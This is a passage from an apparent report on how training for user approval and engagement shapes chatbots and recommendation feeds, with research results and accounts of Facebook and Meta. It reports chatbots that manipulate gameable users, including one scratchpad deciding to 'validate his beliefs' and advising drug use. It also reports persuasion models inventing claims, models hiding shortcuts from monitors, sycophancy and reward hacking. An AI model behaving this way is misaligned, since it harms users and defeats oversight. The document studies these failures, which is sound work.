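Using vetoed replies as bad examples should counteract this drift, as should the penalties in constrained training, but neither addresses subtle steering that the judge lets through. The judge may also have been too weak. A better one might have caught more of the steering, but it would still have needed a cutoff, and users would still have preferred some replies close to it.

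### Reading the model's reasoning

To look for signs of manipulation, the researchers also had a therapy chatbot plan its replies on a scratchpad that the user couldn't see. The chatbot had been trained on users of whom 10% were gameable. In one case, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through his work week. When the notes on the user described him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot wrote on the scratchpad that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back", and it told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot warned him against a relapse.

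Such open statements of a harmful motive were rare. In the scratchpad, the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Yet when the researchers asked the same model whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no. Training had rewarded only the replies, not the written reasoning, so the justifications seem to have developed as a side effect. They may not reflect what caused the replies, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked the model to explain its motives.

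Even imperfect reasoning of this kind could help a developer notice a problem, so letting training act directly on the reasoning is risky. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The passage describes a small training run in which the model, under such pressure, discussed its shortcuts less often and took more of them without mentioning them.

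### How realistic are these experiments?

Williams and colleagues designed their settings so that the model could game user feedback. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, a user who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, which they admit is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation could emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. They also had trouble training on longer conversations, so most of their results come from one or two exchanges and are weak evidence about manipulation that builds up over weeks.

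Simulated users rated the replies. This is understandable, since it would be unethical to expose real patients to a chatbot that learns to encourage drug use, but it leaves open whether real ratings would produce the same effect. The 2% result makes this limitation less serious, because only a small minority of real users would have to behave like the simulated ones. The high ratings for Claude conversations that left users with false beliefs suggest that some do. For training to pick up the pattern in a real product, this minority would also have to give enough feedback and differ recognizably from other users.

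### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) studied a related kind of approval in *Moloch's Bargain* and checked part of their results with real people. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose one.

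The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the readers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful but did not filter out misleading messages before training. They then used GPT-4o to check messages on 1,024 new items per task for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

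| Harm measured | Qwen: gain in wins | Qwen: harmful messages before and after | Llama: gain in wins | Llama: harmful messages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | +3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
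| Disinformation on social media | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | +7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases. El and Zou call this trade "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that a model gains competitive success but loses alignment. Some of the changes were small but consequential. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the post from the model trained with text feedback gave the number as 80. In another case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

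The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in social media engagement. The first number is a relative increase, from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, while the second is a gain in percentage points. Measured in percentage points, disinformation rose by 3.1. That is still a serious increase, but the two figures don't show that harm grew 25 times as fast as engagement. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains from one training run with harms from another.

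To check the simulation, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People said they would be more likely to buy based on the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation predicted. This is good evidence that training on simulated customers can produce text that real customers prefer.

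It is much weaker evidence that real customers reward deception. After training, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. The average rose mostly because one check of the original model gave an unusually low result. People may therefore have preferred the new pitches because they were better written.

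The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still increased, by averages of 19% and 18% relative to the original models. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%. Populism is a debatable measure of harm because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can reflect genuine public sentiment. They count it because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people.

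### Persuasion and its countermeasures

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made false claims easier to identify by using 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, a London court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played a juror that reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability over three exchanges.

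One version of the prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% afterward. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. They also became more common when the researchers tested the trained models on selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

Honest methods could also have earned a high reward. Wei and colleagues compared 42 persuasion strategies and found that those most closely linked to success included logical argument and anchoring, as well as misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's beliefs and false information. The reward didn't distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable strategies, so training could reinforce whichever ones the model found first.

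Some of the models' false claims were apparently errors rather than deliberate deception. The researchers took invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. The later inventions were more obviously false, yet models from later in training were worse at recognizing inventions. They accepted even more of them when asked in the middle of the trial. Training on persuasion seems to have weakened the models' ability to tell what the evidence supported.

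This may be why teaching the models to detect invented claims didn't reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for unacceptable strategies. With this combination, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

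The penalty worked in a setting where the judge could compare every claim with a complete list of evidence. No such list exists for marriage advice, and medical questions fall in between. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses real patients' questions and a deliberately faulty judge that gives the chatbot partial credit for pleasing the user. It also compares the chatbot's answers with physicians' replies. Because those replies provide an independent standard, researchers can see when higher rewards stop reflecting better medical advice.

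Other researchers accept that the monitor will miss some harm and try to limit what the model learns from those misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a method that directs what a model learns from flagged misbehavior into one part of its network, which developers can then remove. The researchers hope that what the model learns from similar, undetected misbehavior will end up in the same part. They tried this on a very small model in six toy tasks, each with a monitor that missed some cases. The method can still fail, depending on which cases the monitor misses. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable cases in an addition task, the trained model exploited the faulty reward about 60% of the time.

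## How do recommendation systems turn the conflict into a feedback loop?

A recommendation feed learns in rounds, much as the chatbots in these experiments did, but from real users. People can click only on posts the feed shows them, so today's ranking affects the behavior data used for tomorrow's. This feedback loop can turn a slight preference for posts that come close to breaking the rules into a feed full of them.

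### How a feed scores a post

A typical feed, like X's, ranks posts by a weighted sum of the actions it predicts, such as likes and comments. If a classifier flags a post, the system can then demote it by multiplying the total by a number below 1:

score = *m* × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …)

Each *p* is the predicted probability of an action, each *w* is that action's weight, and *m* is the demotion multiplier, which is 1 for posts that no classifier has flagged.

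*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes Facebook's version, drawing on internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed. Facebook gave each post a single score every time a user refreshed the feed, and it could halve the score of a post its algorithms classified as bad. The average post scored a few hundred points, so halving the score usually pushed a post far down the feed.

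In 2019, however, a Facebook data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion points, and halving that score still left a post at the top of the feed. Bringing it down to 300 would take about 22 halvings. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

### A small model of the loop

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose borderline posts, which come close to breaking the rules, start with 5% of all views. Each view of a borderline post gets 1.2 times as much engagement as a view of an ordinary post, and the feed distributes each round's views in proportion to the previous round's engagement.

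The ratio of borderline to ordinary views then grows by 20% per round, starting at 5 to 95. After ten rounds it is about 31 to 95, so borderline posts get 25% of views. After twenty it is about 192 to 95, so they get 67%, even though users' tastes haven't changed.

Demotion changes the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.2 × *m*. Growth stops only if the new factor is below 1, so *m* has to be below about 0.83. The table shows borderline posts' share of views under different policies.

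| Cut to flagged posts' scores | Borderline posts flagged | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% | 67% | 93% |
| 10% | All | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| 50% | All | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 80% | 6% | 29% | 71% |

In the last row, the flagged posts almost vanish. But the fifth of borderline posts that the classifier misses starts with 1% of views and keeps growing, so the demotion only delays the takeover by about nine rounds. Removing the flagged posts instead of demoting them would barely change these figures. To stop the growth, the company has to catch more borderline posts or reduce their 1.2 advantage by changing which engagement counts.

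The same arithmetic applies to posts that break the rules. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content. According to a transcript from Grabien, he conceded that "we're gonna catch less bad stuff" but said that fewer innocent people would lose their posts. In the small model, catching 50% of harmful posts instead of 80% raises their share after twenty rounds from 29% to 50%. The model doesn't count wrongful removals, which the change was meant to reduce.

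In real feeds, people get bored, new posts compete for attention, and the system learns each user's tastes separately, so the growth of borderline posts could stop well before they take over.

### When the feed changes its users

People's tastes may also change with what they see. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang and colleagues (2019) separate two effects that people often confuse. They use "filter bubble" to mean that a system shows each user only a limited selection, and "echo chamber" to mean that repeated exposure to something strengthens or weakens the user's interest in it. They then derive mathematical conditions under which the feedback loop becomes degenerate, meaning that users' interests move to extremes.

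In the small model, an echo chamber would increase the 1.2 advantage over time. A demotion multiplier of 0.8 would stop the growth at first but fail once the advantage passed 1.25, so a company would have to keep checking whether its demotions were still strong enough.

*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticizes Jiang and colleagues for treating users and items as independent of each other. Many real systems recommend items that similar users liked, so one person's clicks affect what others see. The theory shows how a feedback loop can run away, but not how quickly this would happen on a particular platform.

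A system can also improve its results by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) gives the example of a recommender that predicts some types of users more accurately than others, and so would perform better if the less predictable users left. A "myopic" algorithm, which optimizes only the immediate result of each recommendation, may never find this strategy. But myopia doesn't prevent every kind of drift. In the small model, borderline posts take over even though the feed never plans ahead.

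In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy on simulated users. They compared an ordinary recommender with one that was penalized for shifting users' preferences, and scored both against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
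| Those users had after using the system | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An A/B test would capture only the first row, because it measures how people respond after the system has influenced them. The ordinary recommender would win the test, even though its recommendations were worthless by the users' original standards. Those standards aren't always the right ones, since someone who discovers opera through a feed may be glad that her tastes have changed.

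### Facebook's borderline posts

Zuckerberg described this problem at Facebook in November 2018, in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. The company's research suggested that people engaged more with a post as it got closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves. The pattern appeared in almost every category, including revealing photos and offensive posts that fell just short of hate speech.

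Some people wanted Facebook to ban more of this material. Zuckerberg replied that stricter rules wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because the pattern seemed to appear wherever Facebook drew the line. He proposed training classifiers to find borderline posts and showing the more sensational ones to fewer people, so that people would no longer gain an audience by posting close to the limit. In a press call the same day, he said Facebook was applying this to misinformation in the feed and to recommendations of groups and pages.

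Under the small model, this is the right kind of remedy, but it works only if the demotion outweighs the extra engagement. Zuckerberg gave no figure for either.

### The weights behind "meaningful social interactions"

Earlier that year, Facebook had changed its feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe how Facebook assigned points to each interaction. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people involved were.

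Before those adjustments, 20 long, angry comments counted as much as 600 likes. The system treated a comment as meaningful whether the writer was comforting a friend or insulting a stranger.

Facebook had two reasons for the change. Zuckerberg said publicly that interacting with friends and family was better for people than passively watching videos, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Internally, employees also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

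Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, although time on the platform fell. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

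People who made posts for a living adapted to the new weights. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. In this second loop, which the small model leaves out, the ranking changes what people post as well as which posts they see, so even a purely chronological feed would become more negative.

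Peretti had a commercial interest in the algorithm, and the Polish figure is the team's own estimate. Neither piece of evidence establishes how much of the change Facebook caused, but both are consistent with warnings from Facebook's data scientists, who wrote that the new ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

### The angry reaction

Engagement signals can be difficult to interpret. Merrill and Oremus report that from 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that it reflected a stronger response. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to express dislike, although the algorithm would count the click in favor of showing similar posts.

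Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the Washington Post for focusing on anger when Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. The criticism is fair regarding Facebook's intentions. Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have added only about 2 billion points a week.

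But even a small number of reactions can matter if they fall mostly on certain posts. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. Employees proposed giving safer reactions more weight than risky ones, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because some were wary of ranking emotions differently. Facebook had cut the weight of all reactions to four points in 2018, and cut it again to one and a half in 2020.

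In September 2020, Facebook finally set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. In this case, Facebook could make the feed safer without losing engagement because the angry reaction had never reliably shown what people wanted.

### What Facebook launched and what it refused

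Other changes did threaten engagement. One was to reduce the influence of "downstream MSI" on political and health posts. This part of the ranking promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed along a chain of reshares. The change limited the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made it in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other topics. She wrote in April 2020 that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Product teams usually use guardrail metrics to stop growth from causing harm, but here they used MSI as a guardrail to stop a safety measure from slowing growth.

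Limiting the change to certain topics also meant relying on classifiers to recognize them. The announcement of Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* acknowledges that the classifier for political content missed much of it in many countries at risk of violence. The employees planned a month-long test of three measures that didn't depend on a post's content:

- slowing posts that were moving quickly through chains of reshares
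- demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares
- removing downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts

In the small model, such measures reduce the 1.2 advantage for every post, including those the classifier misses. The employees reported that in crises in places such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, these measures had caught more of the content that might lead to violence than any others. The measures also slow harmless posts that spread in the same way, which is a problem if a post contains, say, an evacuation notice. The planned test therefore tracked "essential content" as well as inflammatory posts, MSI and sessions (the number of times people open Facebook).

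The number of sessions, or times users opened Facebook, decided the outcome of another experiment. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts with bad scores. Users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts remained than in the first version, but sessions didn't fall, and Facebook approved the second version.

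A weak demotion may only slow the loop, as the 10% cut does in the table. Roose and colleagues don't give the strength of either demotion, so it isn't clear whether the approved version stopped the growth of such posts or delayed it.

Employees also set aside a proposal for reasons other than engagement. In April 2020, they proposed demoting pages that built audiences by copying posts that had already gone viral. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that these pages received 19% of views of pages' posts but 64% of views of misinformation from pages. Views of their posts were therefore about 7.6 times as likely to be views of misinformation as views of other pages' posts. The employees expected no loss of sessions or likes, but after meeting Zuckerberg, they set the plan aside for work with a "clearer integrity impact". He did approve their proposal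 to demote posts based on each user's own feedback.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told TIME that researchers did pursue the idea, that early results didn't show a significant effect, and that they were free to continue. That may be true. The 64% figure shows where misinformation appeared, but users might have found similar posts elsewhere if Facebook had demoted those pages.

In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a Facebook employee wrote that the communications and public policy teams often stopped other changes when they could harm powerful political actors. Roose and colleagues give the example of a classifier for "hate bait", meaning posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules. Facebook used it only on groups after the policy team determined that using it on pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people familiar with the discussions.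 Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed their account, saying that the tool could punish publishers for their followers' comments and that opponents could exploit it by flooding a page with abuse. Those would be good reasons to limit such a classifier even without political concerns.

Facebook's general reply, an internal memo titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defends MSI as based on research into well-being. It points out that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries with heavy social media use. It also puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%. These are good arguments against calling Facebook the main cause of polarization, but they don't address its own researchers' narrower finding that certain weights gave harmful posts a larger audience.

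Another reason for caution is that any employee could post on Facebook's internal network, sometimes with little knowledge of the subject, according to a source quoted in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. A complaint about political influence is therefore weaker evidence than a team's report of its own experiment. The reports on sessions and the angry reaction are the most useful evidence because they describe what happened when Facebook changed the ranking.

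### Do users want what engagement ranking selects?

Independent researchers have tested whether this kind of ranking gives people what they say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalized timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

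The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings typically vary. The engagement-based timeline contained more hostility toward the opposing political side (0.24 SD) and more anger (0.47 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. These tweets also made people feel worse about the opposing side.

Participants slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based timeline overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that engagement ranking increased time on the platform, so usage figures alone would not have revealed this dissatisfaction.

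Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the participant's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same, apparently because participants disliked attacks on their own side more than attacks on the other. Using hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the participant's own side.

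The audit compared two timelines at one moment and didn't have participants use a different feed over time. The third timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already chosen. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm affects whom people follow and what those accounts post, which shapes the chronological timeline too.

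### What happens when researchers change the feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' policy views more conservative. Switching the other way had little effect on their views.

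The loop explains the difference. Users of the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and the University of St.Gallen reports that they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. Their chronological feeds therefore still contained some of what the algorithm had selected. A company that turns off a harmful ranking algorithm can't assume its effects will disappear. However, the experiment didn't change which party people identified with, and a shift in policy views isn't in itself a safety harm.

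Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which they tried chronological feeds, removed reshares or showed people less from like-minded sources. They found no detectable effect on polarization. These results are evidence against the idea that ranking quickly makes individuals more hostile. But they don't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and publishers had no reason to post differently for a small group of participants.

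Some newer experiments that changed the ranking more selectively have found small effects. In a 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension moved polarizing posts lower in people's X feeds for ten days. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives reordered posts using classifiers for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news from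 credible sources.

Across all five, the gap in feelings toward the parties shrank by 1.5 points, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so safer ranking doesn't always reduce engagement.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy toward political opponents or support for partisan violence. They tested ten main outcomes. Even if none had really changed, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result as strong as the one for polarization. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar result, which makes a fluke less likely, but the effect is small.

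Users also reported slightly worse experiences. Adding news to the feed was one of the two treatments that significantly reduced polarization, but it also worsened users' experiences the most. Demoting outrage while promoting constructive posts reduced polarization by almost as much, without significantly worsening their experience. So asking people how they feel about a feed, instead of counting their clicks, doesn't remove the conflict between what they like and what may be good for society.

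The extension worked only on desktop computers and changed participants' feeds but not those of the people posting. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect because creators would adapt. The accounts of Polish parties make that plausible, though the experiment couldn't test it.

### Feeds and directories of AI-made content

AI-generated videos could speed up the part of the loop that runs through creators. A political party has to notice which posts do well and change how it writes, but someone with a video generator can post hundreds of variations and make more of whichever ones the feed promotes. If a classifier demotes some of them, the creator can drop those and copy the ones it missed, without understanding the classifier or intending to evade it. In the small model, the classifier always misses a fifth of borderline posts, but this trial and error would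 make that fraction grow.

A directory of chatbot characters can create a similar loop if the app ranks them by popularity. Suppose 1,000 people each talk to a tutor and a romantic companion, sending an average of 10 messages to the tutor and 60 to the companion. The characters tie if the app ranks them by number of users, but the companion leads by six to one if the app counts messages. The companion's higher rank brings it new users, whose messages help keep it there.

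A safety score could lower the companion's rank, but it would have to account for what happens in conversations. A classifier that reads only a character's name and description can't detect harm that develops there. One that reads the conversations can block a dangerous reply, but the app will keep sending new users to the same character unless the classifier's findings also affect the directory ranking.

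## What happened when companies tuned chatbots for engagement in live products?

Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It tuned them mainly for engagement, through a process it calls CharacterFlywheel. In March 2026, its engineers published detailed figures on how much engagement increased, but none on how often the characters gave harmful replies.

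### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta started from its own Llama 3.1 model. It judged the first seven versions mostly by human comparisons and automated tests, launched the product in July 2024, and then released eight more versions. It ran a week-long A/B test for each of the eight, typically with 10% of users on the new version and 10% on the current one.

The engineers used two engagement signals, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages, so someone who chats on two days out of seven counts as 2/7. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who are active at all. Messages raise depth by the same amount whether the user is in distress or having fun.

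The table also gives a win rate, which is how often a reward model rated the new version's replies above the previous version's. Meta calculated this rate on prompts from real users and on prompts from its own staff and testers.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
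| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, though not the same seven. Five of the gains on each measure were statistically significant. If every change had lasted, multiplying them together would give about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth. That is probably too generous, since a one-week test can't distinguish lasting interest from curiosity about something new.

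Pictures contributed to these gains along with better conversation. Letting users ask characters for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. Letting characters send them without being asked helped raise it by another 2.1% in the next version.

### Why Meta's engineers didn't train directly on thumbs-ups

The main reward came from annotators, who chatted with the characters and chose between replies, mostly by how engaging the replies were. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions. Meta trained reward models on these choices and had to update them as new conversations came in, because older reward models agreed with annotators on only 50% to 55% of the pairs from later live chats, barely better than chance. Even the newest model agreed with them on only 65% of live-chat pairs overall.

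Meta first had the language model write several replies to each prompt, scored them with the reward models, and trained the language model to imitate the highest-scoring replies, along with examples of safe behavior. It then ran a short stage that used preference data to fix urgent safety and style problems. Finally, it used the reward models in reinforcement learning, which focused on engagement.

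The engineers also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions usually matched the annotator-based reward model on which version was better, but the engineers judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

Users often ignored clarifying questions and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. A chatbot that first asked the user why she wants to stop her medicine would therefore score lower. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery and pleasantries like "have a good night" are common, so training on them would teach the chatbot to flatter users. The engineers compared this to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

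The share of positive ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role play and image generation. A predictor could do well without using any information from the reply, by detecting the activity or whether the user already seemed happy beforehand.

Meta therefore used these predictions only as extra scores to help choose which replies the model would imitate. This puts less pressure on the model than reinforcement learning does, because each ranking covers only a few replies the model has already written. Some pressure remains because the model still learns from the highest-ranked replies.

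Apart from the point about flattery, these objections are about whether a reaction accurately measures the quality of a reply. They don't cover cases where a user sincerely likes a reply that is bad for her. Annotators who choose the more engaging reply may also miss that problem, because they won't have to live with the advice.

Changing the reward also didn't always stop unwanted habits. In one experiment, the engineers hid emojis from the reward model so that replies couldn't score higher for using them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the language model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The engineers concluded that they had to clean up the training conversations as well as the reward.

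### The failure of version 12

Version 12 was the best yet by the reward model's scores, winning 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts. But it won only 43.7% on internal prompts, and in the live test that followed, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

The engineers concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies whose high reward-model scores were unreliable. They adopted a rule of thumb to keep a new version's win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. They also began treating a large gap between user and internal prompts as a warning.

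Their figures support the warning about gaps better than they support the limit. Versions 11 and 14 both went over 65% on user prompts and were among the most successful, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth. But their gaps between the two sets of prompts were about 3 and 11 points, compared with 27 for version 12. One failure is also very little evidence for an exact threshold.

Meta discovered this failure because engagement fell. If a version had instead learned to keep people talking by encouraging their delusions, engagement would have risen. The live test and the rule of thumb might then have missed the problem, leaving only the safety checks to catch it.

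### What Meta's safety figures leave out

Meta ran safety classifiers when someone created or changed a character, when users chatted, and when engineers collected conversations for training. If a new character failed any required rule, the system rejected it. Human reviewers handled uncertain cases and characters that users had reported. During chats, the system rejected unsafe prompts and replies. A new model could go live only after passing automated evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

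The engineers wanted to reduce false refusals as well as safety violations. They report that false refusals on user prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%, but their appendix lists 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15, with a low of 14.9% in between. Both sets of figures show false refusals falling by more than half, but it is unclear whether the final model wrongly refused under 5% of requests or about 20%.

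Meta didn't report how often any version gave harmful replies, although its full results table covers false refusals, emojis, lists, school-level mathematics and whether the characters answered in the right language. We therefore can't weigh the engagement gains against any change in harm.

The other measures don't fill this gap. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8, and the share that didn't sound preachy rose from 76% to 95% between versions 4 and 11. A model that had become more willing to endorse bad ideas would also sound more positive and less preachy. Meta counted both changes as improvements, and many users would agree, since lectures from a fictional character are tiresome.

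The launch checks may have kept harm low throughout. Passing a check shows that a version met Meta's standard, which depended on the company's content rules for chatbots. It doesn't show whether that version came closer to failing than the one before. A table of harmful replies by version, alongside the engagement table, would have shown this.

### Chai's earlier experiment

Meta was cautious about user reactions, whereas Chai Research trained reward models on what users did (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). Chai's companion app let people talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, which Chai had further trained on novels and other literature. It wrote four possible replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one to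 send.

To train the reward model, the researchers labeled each past reply as engaging or not based on what the user did next, without asking anyone to rate it. In one version, a reply was engaging if the user sent enough further messages. In another, it was engaging if the user didn't press the button to get a different reply. A third version required both. They tested each version against a chatbot with no reward model for 30 days, using separate groups of new users.

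| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. The best chatbot by one engagement signal can therefore differ from the best by another, even before anyone considers safety, and a company that maximizes time per visit may not serve its own long-term interests.

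Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Each tenfold increase in the behavior data used for training added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length.

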